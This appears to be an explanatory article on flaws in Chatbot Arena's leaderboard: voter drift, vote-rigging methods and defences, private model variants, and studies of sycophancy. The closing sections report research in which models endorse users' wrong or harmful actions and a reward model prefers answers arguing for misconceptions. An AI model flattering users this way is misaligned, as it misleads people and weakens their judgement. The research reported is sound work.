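Nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes are careless. A careless vote looks like an honest but unusual opinion, and even patient, well-instructed people disagree about open questions, so the site can't simply throw out votes that go against the majority. Zhao and colleagues think careless people would be easier to spot than careless votes. People who disagree about single answers tend to agree more on which models are better overall, so a user whose overall votes are unrelated to everyone else's stands out.

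They don't want Arena to discard arbitrary votes. If good models do equally well on most of what people ask, their scores should be close. Such questions become a problem when they crowd out the ones on which models differ.

### Voters become harder to please

Voters can also change over time. People often complain that a chatbot has got worse, and sometimes the company has changed it. Chen and colleagues tested whether the voters had changed instead. Their paper describes each voter as having a private threshold for an acceptable answer. They used 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed fixed. These were either dated versions that a company had promised not to alter or models whose finished files anyone could download.

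For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while ties stayed level. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and that share had no trend in 2024. Over seven months it changed by between −1.9 and +1.9 percentage points, while rejections rose by about 14 points. In the first months of the data, in 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points, although there were few voters and few models then.

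A change in who visits the site can't explain the whole rise, because the same voters became harsher. Among 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, rejections of the same pair rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were harsher too, by 1.25 points on their first vote for each month later that they arrived. (The data identify a voter by a scrambled network address, which several people may share.)

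The main alternative explanation for the rise is that questions got harder. When the researchers controlled for the prompt's language, whether it involved code or math, and seven difficulty labels, the rise was still 1.63 points a month. On easy English questions it was 1.30. But the data don't include the prompts, so nobody could check how verdicts changed on identical questions, and some of the rise may come from differences the labels don't capture.

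Better models probably raised people's expectations. An average model on Arena in August 2024 would beat an average one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet across all battles voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). But model quality rose almost linearly over time, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew over those months. It's also unclear whether people demanded more or just read more closely.

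Arena's formula treats a vote rejecting both answers as a tie, so if voters' standards rise, the models' order should stay the same but their scores should move closer together. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the decisive votes, and every other vote counts as half a win for each model. If 70% of votes are decisive, the stronger model wins 61.7% overall, a gap of 83 points. If more rejections lower the decisive share to 56% without changing anyone's preference between the two models, it wins 59.3%, a gap of 66 points.

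Changing standards are a bigger problem for direct measures of acceptability. A company that tracked its model's rejection or thumbs-down rate could conclude that an unchanged model was getting worse. Training data can also become unreliable, since an answer that people accepted in 2023 might have been rejected in 2024.

Chen and colleagues use the fixed models to correct for the drift. For each model, they estimate the monthly change in rejections from pairs that don't include it, then subtract that change from the model's own figures. If a model's rejection rate rises by 8 points while the rate in the other pairs rises by 7, only 1 point could reflect a change in the model. Before the correction, 17 of 18 frequently judged models seemed to be getting worse. Afterward, only three did and one seemed to be getting better, while the average increase in the rejection rate fell from 1.40 points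 a month to 0.19.

This works only if a site keeps offering old models for people to judge, which costs money and gives some visitors worse answers. The corrected figure also shows only whether the model has changed. If people now need more from a chatbot than they did two years ago, the uncorrected figure better reflects how satisfied they are.

### Near-copies and the limits of one score

Even if preferences are stable, one number per model may not describe them well. The Bradley–Terry model follows from Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is available. For pairs, this assumption lets Arena add score gaps to predict the results of battles between models that haven't been compared directly.

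Economists have long known that how two options fare against a third doesn't always predict how they fare against each other. Given two recordings of the same piece of music, one slightly clearer than the other, nearly everyone picks the clearer one because the recordings differ in no other way. When each is compared with a different piece, people choose mainly by which music they prefer, so the two recordings do about equally well and appear to be almost equal.

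AI companies release many near-copies, such as new versions and different sizes of one model. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for the same pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. They added a multiplier to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (a − b)

For unrelated models, k is 1. Excluding ties, the researchers estimated k at 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, the large version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the small one in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, whereas their results against the same opponents implied 60.3%. This corresponds to a gap of 105 Arena points instead of 73.

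Related models also tied more often than unrelated ones, so the estimates depend on how the formula treats ties. When the researchers counted a tie as half a win, as Arena does, the multipliers shrank to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern, but each multiplier was uncertain. The human evidence also covers only pairs of answers, because Arena never shows people three at once. When four language models chose among three answers, adding a near-copy took votes mostly from the original, as the theory predicts. The effect was small, and its average across the four models was not clearly above zero when the researchers compared choices within the same prompt.

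Correcting the scores hardly changes the leaderboard. Scores moved by 2.2 points on average and 8 points at most, and no model moved by more than three places, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. A shift of 2 points could still reorder neighbors in a table as crowded as the one from November 2026, but the margins of error already make those places doubtful. The correction also has little effect on predictions for related models with nearly equal scores. Even with the largest multiplier, Carbon's predicted win rate against Argon would go from 51.0% to 51.4%.

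The choice of opponents matters to a company that wants to know how far its new version beats its old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between two related models were enough to estimate their win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many the researchers added.

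## Can outsiders rig a public vote?

Anyone who wants to push a model up Arena's ranking, such as a fan of the company that made it, has to know which of the two anonymous answers it wrote. This anonymity is the site's main protection against rigging, and it matters because Arena invites visitors to vote as often as they like.

Public votes are vulnerable because language models have recognizable writing. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily software can pick out one model's answers. The researchers, who included Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, collected 50 answers from each of 22 models to each of many prompts. They then trained a simple classifier based only on how often each word appears. Half of the test answers came from the chosen model, so guessing would have been right 50% of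 the time. The classifier was right 92% to 96% of the time on ordinary English prompts, and more than 95% of the time for most models on the most revealing kinds of prompt. Answer length alone was enough to be right about 70% of the time.

Arena filters out conversations that reveal a model's name, but a model's choice of words can still identify it. The site can't remove those words without changing the answers that people are supposed to judge.

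Each of those classifiers works for one prompt, but Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a more general one in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. On prompts it had not seen in training, it identified which of 25 models had written an answer about 79% of the time, compared with 4% for random guessing. On answers that three models gave on the real Arena site, it got at least 22 right in every batch of 30.

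A person may be able to recognize a model's answers without software. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, by Castle, a company that works on bot detection, describes an informal test in which the writer repeatedly put similar questions to Arena and soon noticed that Google's answers tended to open the same way. Arena also shows the models' names after each vote, so visitors learn a little more about each model's style every time they vote.

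### A thousand false votes

Huang, Nasr and colleagues then simulated an attack on an offline copy of the leaderboard that was built from about 1.7 million past votes and lacked Arena's defenses. Their simulated attacker recognizes the target model with 95% accuracy, votes for it to raise its rank or against it to lower it, and skips battles where it doesn't detect that model.

| Model | Move | False votes | Prompts submitted |
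|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The often-quoted figure of about a thousand votes comes from results like these, but it leaves out most of the attacker's work. With 129 models on the leaderboard, a given model appears in roughly one battle in 65, so the attacker has to submit tens of thousands of prompts to cast several hundred useful votes.

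The attacker will also misidentify some models. At a 5% error rate, the attacker would wrongly believe the chosen model is present in at least 2,200 of 45,000 battles, while it would actually be present in about 700. The mistaken votes go to many different models and should mostly cancel out, but they give the site more unusual behavior to detect.

A new model near the top is probably easier to manipulate than most of the models in the table. It has few votes, so each false vote moves its score further, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows the site to show new and leading models more often than others. In late November 2026, Carbon had so few votes that, by a rough calculation, fewer than 100 false votes against it would have erased its lead over Argon if Arena had counted them.

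### Votes in other models' battles

An attacker who waits for one battle in 65 makes no use of nearly all the others. Min and colleagues found that votes in those other battles can also help the attacker. Arena fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models can change how a third compares with them.

Suppose an attacker favors model T, which ranks just below model A. The two have never met, but both have played a third model, C. A has beaten C in 64 of 100 battles, and T has beaten C in 60 of 100. The Bradley–Terry model sets each gap to match the odds of winning:

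A's lead over C = 400 × log₁₀(64/36) ≈ 100 points

T's lead over C = 400 × log₁₀(60/40) ≈ 70 points

A is therefore about 30 points ahead of T. Now the attacker enters ten more battles between A and C and votes for C every time. A's record becomes 64 wins and 46 losses:

A's new lead over C = 400 × log₁₀(64/46) ≈ 57 points

T's lead over C is still 70 points, so T is now 13 points ahead of A without taking part in any of the ten battles. Seven false votes would have been enough to put T ahead.

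The effect is weaker when T and A have also battled each other, because those results help determine the gap between them. If all the models are about equally strong and every pair has battled equally often, a false vote for C against A moves the gap between T and A half as far as a false vote for T against A. The attacker makes up for this by having more battles to vote in. To climb ten places, T has to pass ten models, and a false vote in any battle that includes one of them can push that model down.

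Min and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million past votes, with six models that started in 92nd place on average. In the easiest version, the attacker knew every model's name. With 5,000 votes, an attacker who voted in every battle raised a model by 5 places on average, while one who voted only when the favored model appeared raised it by 1. With 20,000 votes the gains were 10 and 5 places, and with 50,000 they were 22 and 13. These vote totals count every battle the attacker entered, so 20,000 votes here correspond to 20,000 submitted prompts in the simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues.

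The researchers also ran a version in which the favored model never appeared in the new battles. It still rose five or six places, which is the most direct evidence that votes on battles between other models can raise a model's rank.

Min and colleagues say in their abstract that hundreds of votes can improve a model's ranking. That is plausible for a single place in the crowded middle of the table, but on average each place took closer to 1,000 votes, even under ideal conditions. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half the battles, the gain from 20,000 votes fell from about 10 places to between 4 and 6.

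Models near the top were harder to move. In a test on 22 other models, including several of the leaders, the average gain was only about two places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from fifth to fourth, and GPT-4o-mini stayed fourth whatever the attacker did. Leading models tend to have more votes, although a newly released leader may not, as Carbon shows.

### Making an attack more expensive

No public site can fully stop somebody who hires enough real people to vote as instructed. The aim of the defenses is to make rigging cost more than it is worth. Huang, Nasr and colleagues break the cost into three parts:

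cost = classifier + (accounts × price per account) + (actions × price per action)

Without defenses, an attacker needs only one account, and each action (a prompt or a vote) costs almost nothing. The attacker therefore pays little more than the $440 that the researchers estimate for training the classifiers. If the site allowed each account only 100 prompts, the attacker would need 450 accounts to send the 45,000 prompts required to lift Gemini from second to first.

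| Defense | What it adds to the attacker's cost | Status at Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Bot checks | Tools that pass for a human visitor | In place before the study; reCAPTCHA being added in 2025 |
| Login | An email address, phone number or social media profile for each account | Being added in 2025 |
| Rate limits | More accounts for the same number of votes | In place before the study |
| Detection of unusual voters | Extra votes that look normal, and replacements for blocked accounts | In place before the study; another filter added in September 2025 |
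| Rejecting or down-weighting repeated prompts | A new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 | Some removal of duplicates, according to Min and colleagues |

If an attacker needed a separate classifier for each prompt, making every prompt new would seem to be the most powerful of these defenses, since 45,000 prompts at $2.20 each would cost $99,000. The general classifier that Min and colleagues built would avoid most of that expense but make more mistakes.

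A site can detect unusual users by calculating how probable each user's votes would be if they had typical preferences, and flagging those whose votes are too improbable. In simulations by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, this method caught attackers who voted at random whenever their favored model was absent. It failed against attackers who followed the public ranking in battles without that model, because their votes looked like everybody else's.

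The researchers suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies the ranking also copies its errors and can be detected. Larger alterations expose more attackers but also mislead honest readers more. When first and second place are as close as they were in November, the site can alter the scores very little.

Min and colleagues tried discarding upsets instead. In the strictest version, a vote didn't count if the losing model had more than a 70% chance of winning. An attack that would have raised a model about 10 places still raised it 6 or 7. The rule would also discard upsets from honest votes, and since it removes only the favorites' losses, it would make strong models look further ahead than they are.

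Arena says its September 2025 filter removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, because those votes are arbitrary and don't reflect the quality of the answers. That description fits careless voters at least as well as hostile ones.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how many votes such checks removed on a much smaller site. Ten AI agents each trained a language model, and people at a conference and online compared the results in blind battles. The researchers counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers, and they dropped every vote from browsers whose votes mostly failed that test. They also excluded the organizers' votes and noisy votes. Of 1,685 votes in ordinary battles, 1,291 (77%) passed, as did 1,319 of 1,444 (91%) in a second round.

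The researchers also planted battles in which one answer was off-topic, and in the first round voters chose correctly in 100 of 102. So people were mostly paying attention, and the 394 rejected votes are not evidence of rigging. A reading-time test is good at catching hurried people, but a patient attacker or a bot can pass it by waiting.

### Bets on the ranking

People with no connection to an AI company now have a financial reason to interfere with the vote. The prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi use Arena's text leaderboard to settle bets on the best AI model. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), traders on Polymarket's monthly market exchanged $36.3 million in December 2025 and $4.2 million in October 2026. Kalshi's October market totaled about $97,000. These totals count every trade, so they are far more than one person could win.

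Kalshi's bets are on a named model, so swapping the ranks of two Google models could change who gets paid, but Polymarket's are on a company. Google had the top three models in late November, so an attacker betting on Anthropic would have had to get one of its models past all three. By a rough calculation, Claude Opus 5.5 would have needed somewhat more than 1,000 false wins to catch the leader, though the bets use the ranking without style control, where the gap may differ. Polymarket's traders gave Anthropic a 1.45% chance on 24 November, so a successful bet at that price would have paid about 69 times the stake, although few such bets may have been for sale.

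Both markets check the leaderboard at a fixed time. For the December bets, Kalshi checks at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on the 31st and Polymarket at noon. False votes that remain until the check can therefore affect the bets, even if Arena removes them the next day.

Castle describes a similar delay in a case from June 2026. A sudden rise in Spotify streams took a song by Malcolm Todd to first place in the service's daily US chart, when Kalshi's traders had put the chance of a number one that month at about 2.5%. Kalshi paid out on the original chart before Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. Nobody has publicly proved that a bettor was behind the streams, and Castle found no evidence that Todd was involved.

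Nobody has publicly documented a real attack that changed Arena's ranking. In a note printed in the January 2025 study by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Arena said it wasn't aware of any attempts. Castle's article discusses the risk to Arena from betting but reports no attack. At least one person has claimed online to have rigged the votes and made $10,000 or more from bets, but the claim is unconfirmed, and outsiders would struggle to check it because Arena releases only a fraction of its data.

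## Can a company climb the ranking without a better model?

An AI company can gain an advantage on Arena without false votes. Before a launch, it can enter several unreleased versions of its model under anonymous labels, see how voters score each one, and release the version that did best. These test versions are called private variants.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count these variants. From January to March 2025, their software opened about 150 battles a day and prompted both models to identify themselves. Arena discards battles like these, so the count didn't affect the ranking. The researchers traced 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had 16 more on the leaderboard for questions about images, which brought its total to 43. The researchers found none from academic labs.

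The count is approximate because it relies on models to identify their makers correctly. One variant, "kronus", named Meta 73 times, but three others attributed to Meta did so only once each. Several models that Arena itself was testing wrongly identified themselves as ChatGPT. Another 14 anonymous models never gave a usable answer.

Many of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals. Arena, then called LMArena, disputed six of their claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, but it did not dispute the number of Meta's variants.

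Two of the six claims are about who was allowed to test. Singh and colleagues write that Arena had an unstated policy of letting a few preferred companies test many variants. LMArena answers that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every company may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing one didn't. The researchers kept both claims in their revised paper of May 2025. We can't tell from their count whether Arena turned smaller labs away or those labs never knew they could ask.

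### Choosing the luckiest variant

Suppose a company tests ten variants that are all equally good. Their scores will still differ, because each score comes from a limited sample of votes. Say the standard error, the typical size of this random error, is 5 points. Arena's printed margins are about twice the standard error, so this matches the ±10 that Carbon had in November 2026. The largest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so the top variant's score will be too high by about

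1.54 × 5 ≈ 7.7 points

That is slightly more than the gap between first and second place in November, and the company gets it by choosing among models of equal quality. The table gives the expected error in Arena points for other cases.

| Equally good variants | 1,000 votes each | 4,800 votes each | 19,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 17 | 8 | 4 |
| 27 | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 | 25 | 11 | 6 |

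In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found a much larger gain of about 100 points in the best score from testing ten variants. They drew each variant's score from a bell curve centered on 1,200, so the gain depends on the curve's width. LMArena objects that they chose this width arbitrarily. A 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. That seems far too wide for one company's final candidates, when only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth in November 2026.

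LMArena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method behind the table gives 14 if each variant has 3,000 votes, so LMArena is roughly right about the size of the luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, also puts the effect at about a tenth of what the researchers claimed. They kept the 100-point figure in the revised paper, but they accept in an appendix that luck fades as votes accumulate. (The appendix uses an approximation that is too high for small numbers of variants. It would give 10.7 points instead of 7.7 in the example above.)

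In March 2025 the researchers also ran a real test, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, ±27 and about ±20, overlap, so the test is not evidence that the copies would rank differently in the long run.

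That is correct. With margins that wide, two identical copies would differ by about 14 points on average, so the result is ordinary luck. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that tested both copies and released the higher-scoring one would still start with a score about 7 points too high on average.

How long the luck lasts depends on how quickly new votes arrive. The winner of the ten variants has 4,800 votes and 7.7 points of luck. If Arena adds new votes to the old ones, this excess will fall to about 4 points after another 4,800 votes and to less than 1 point after 43,000. If Arena drops the old votes, the excess will disappear at once. A company can put the inflated score in its launch announcement before new votes correct it.

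Some of this luck is unavoidable, because the top model on any leaderboard was probably lucky even if every company enters only one. *The Leaderboard Lottery* examines this with data modeled on a different leaderboard that uses fixed tests. When the researchers resampled the test questions, the reported winner was truly the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. A simulated version of Arena was similarly unstable. Private testing adds to the problem by giving some companies more chances to be lucky.

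### Choosing the variant that voters like

Private variants usually do differ, since a company has little reason to test ten copies of the same thing. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the standard error is still 5. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2 points, and the top variant should appear to lead the average by

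1.54 × 11.2 ≈ 17.2 points

On average, 10² / (10² + 5²), or 80%, of that lead is real, so about 13.8 points are real and 3.4 are luck. New votes will remove the 3.4 points, but the 13.8 will remain however many people vote, because voters prefer that variant.

LMArena considers private testing beneficial because it helps companies find their best models. That argument works if the variant voters prefer is also the more useful one. But Arena's voters also reward length and formatting, so a company that picks variants by score will tend to pick those with longer, more heavily formatted answers, even if it isn't trying to. It may end up with a higher-scoring model that is no better at anything else.

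Singh and colleagues have little evidence about how much real variants differ. They tested two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. If the margins of error were like those for the identical copies, the 38-point gap would only just exceed what luck could plausibly produce. One pair is also far too few to estimate how much a company gains from testing 27 variants.

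### The case of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025. Its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*, included an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version", which ranked second on the leaderboard. The version that people could download was different.

Arena then tested the downloadable version. It ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Tech Edition reported in *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were among the models above it. Most of these had been available for some time.

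Arena said that Meta had not interpreted Arena's rules as it expects companies to, and that the announcement should have stated more plainly that the tested version was customized "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for the public to inspect and said it was updating its rules. Meta had called the version experimental, but a reader of the announcement could easily have taken 1,417 for the score of the released model.

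More votes would not have corrected this error, because they would only have measured the experimental version more precisely while people downloaded the other one. The drop of 30 places may exaggerate the difference between the two versions, because scores on the leaderboard are close together. It still suggests that a company can gain a lot by tuning a model for Arena's voters, although the two versions may also have differed in other ways.

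### More battles and more data

Companies also differed in how often their models appeared on the site. Singh and colleagues estimated each model's daily share of the battles they sampled. The highest share was 34%, reached by an unreleased Google model on one day and by OpenAI's newly released GPT-4.5 on another. The highest share for any model from the startup Reka or the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI was about 3%.

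These peaks come from samples of only 100 to 200 battles a day, and picking the highest share favors companies with many models, just as picking the best of ten variants inflates a score. But luck alone could hardly produce a difference between 3% and 34%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

The main advantage of appearing more often in Arena is the extra data a company can collect. Frequent appearances don't raise a model's score directly, because Arena gives less weight to battles between common pairs, and the extra votes mainly narrow the margin of error. But a company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it, whereas a developer whose model runs on another company's computers often has to rely on public data or ask Arena for a 20% sample of the model's battles. Entering more variants also brings in more prompts.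 When Cohere went from one variant to three for the study, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Arena had run about 3 million battles by then, each between two models, so each company's share comes to roughly 1.2 million prompts. The academic and nonprofit labs that the researchers singled out (the Allen Institute, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley) had received less than 1% combined.

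LMArena also objected to the 8.8% share for open-source models. It said that this figure leaves out models such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download but only under a more restrictive license, and that open models of both kinds made up 40.9%. The revised paper gives 8.8% for 41 fully open-source models and 29.7% for 83 others that people can download. The total is 38.5%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

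### What Arena data is worth

Past prompts are useful to a company partly because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To find out how much a company could gain from such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere base model, with Arena battles making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, and all three copies received the same total amount of training.

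The researchers then compared the three copies with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. They used GPT-4o to choose the better answer. They also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
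| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against the same opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, an increase of 112%, which is equivalent to about 205 points on Arena's scale. The MMLU scores didn't improve, and the researchers take this as a sign that the gain was specific to Arena. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and a short round of training on example answers was unlikely to add much of that.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard differs from Arena because it has fixed prompts and no human voters. The researchers defend the test by citing a 98.6% correlation between its rankings and Arena's. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, because the model could learn to write answers that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do. The later conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* states that the 112% gain was on ArenaHard, so the researchers seem to have accepted the point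 about what they measured. They still hold that Arena data brings a substantial advantage.

The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from training on the questions that Arena visitors ask. Some of it may have come from copying better answers, because Arena data also contains answers from other models, many of them stronger than the small model in the test. A leading company would gain much less from copying those answers, although it would also have far more Arena data than the researchers used.

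### What the rules allow now

Arena still lets companies test several variants of a model before release, as far as Arena's capacity allows. Each variant has its own anonymous label and stays on the site until it has enough votes or the company withdraws it. Arena then gives the results to the company privately and removes the variant. Up to 80% of battles can include an unreleased model, since the policy reserves only 20% for pairs of public models.

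If the company later releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. LMArena originally planned to do this only for companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule applies to every privately tested model but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

Arena also has a rule that covers cases like Maverick's. It can list a model up to two weeks before general release if visitors can already chat with the model on Arena. The company must confirm in writing that the listed model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Under Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, a company could still change a public model's behavior in a smaller way by choosing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model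 receives before the user's message. The current policy no longer includes that permission.

Arena has adopted some of what Singh and colleagues recommended, but not their main proposal, to publish the score of every variant.

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Companies can withdraw unreleased models, and Arena shares those results only with them. Nobody can stop the test of a public model. |
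| Limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Favor pairs of models whose results are least certain | Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The last recommendation came from a finding that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models had dropped out more often (88% to 89%) than proprietary ones (80%). Retirement can distort a ranking if visitors' questions change. For example, a model that is good at code gains nothing from a later rise in coding questions if it has already left the site.

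When the study came out, Arena defended its rules by saying that it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that a company that sees all its scores can release the variant with the highest one. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its maker had tested and their scores. Readers can learn from the preliminary label that a score may include some luck, but not whether the company chose from two variants or 27. The label also doesn't correct for tuning, since new voters probably have much the same tastes as earlier ones.

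### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it launched a paid service that gives AI companies and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's annualized revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a full year) had reached $100 million by June 2026, more than three times the December figure. Customers pay for what they use, so that rate could fall.

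Arena has a possible conflict of interest because it sells analysis to companies whose models it ranks. It decides how many variants it has room for, how often each model appears and what to do when a company breaks the rules, and it could lose a large customer over a strict decision. The service could also affect the ranking without any favoritism, because a company that buys a detailed analysis of what Arena's voters like can use it to tune its next model for them. Nobody has publicly shown that a payment changed a score.

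Arena's policy doesn't mention paying customers. Its closest statement on the matter predates the service. Replying to the charge of favoritism, LMArena said that the same rules apply to everyone and that large labs submit more models because they develop more. Arena also argues that anyone can audit the leaderboard, because it publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data. Outsiders can use these to check how Arena turns votes into scores, but not how many variants a customer tested, because Arena appears to remove private battles from the data before releasing it, according to Singh and colleagues.

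## Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Arena's style control doesn't correct for answers that win votes by taking the user's side. How much this matters depends on how strongly people prefer such answers, which most research on sycophancy doesn't measure. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the usual tests, such as asking a model "Are you sure?" after it gives a correct answer. None of these tests measured how people perceive the model's reply.

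### What predicted a rater's choice

An early attempt to measure the preference itself used HH-RLHF, the set of conversations that Anthropic collected from hired workers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from it and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features. The features included how truthful an answer was, how empathetic it was, and whether it matched the user's beliefs. A feature counted as +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted a weight to each feature:

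P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃))

The formula is the same Bradley–Terry curve, with features in place of models. Each weight estimates how much a feature helps an answer when the other 22 are equal. The formula predicted the worker's choice in 71.3% of pairs that were not used to fit it, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data (roughly 72%).

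Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer a worker chose, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Workers also favored truthful answers, other things being equal. Many users' beliefs are correct, so some of the preference for answers that matched them was probably justified. The formula can separate a preference for agreement from a preference for truth only as well as GPT-4 could judge what was true.

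### Persuasive answers to false beliefs

Sharma and colleagues then looked at cases where the user was definitely wrong. They gathered 266 common misconceptions, about half from an existing test of false beliefs and a podcast that debunks health fads, and the rest from GPT-4. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. They prepared three answers to each prompt: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception. To make the sycophantic answer as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

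The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic answer, which was the best of thousands, while the correction gave no reasons. The reward model may therefore have been responding to the fuller answer. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher. Even then, for the hardest misconceptions (those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true), it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

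Five crowd workers also compared each explained correction with its paired sycophantic answer. They usually chose the correction too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes show how often a good argument for something false can fool people who don't already believe it. The experiment didn't include people who held the misconceptions, who might have found the sycophantic answers more appealing.

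### Advice about people's own conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) put people closer to that position in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

People endorsed the action in 39% of ordinary requests for advice. The models also answered 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's action 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, which included forging a former supervisor's signature.

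The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, because people's rate on the Reddit posts was zero and no rate can be 49% higher than zero. The rates for advice and harmful acts also leave out answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For a typical model, that left only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. Models may take the user's side less often than the headline figure suggests, because they often avoid taking a side.

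Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such answers affect readers. (Preregistered means that the researchers published their plan before collecting data.) In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read an answer that either approved or disapproved of the writer's actions. In the third, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an approving or disapproving chatbot. The approving chatbot took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models do. The table shows the effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

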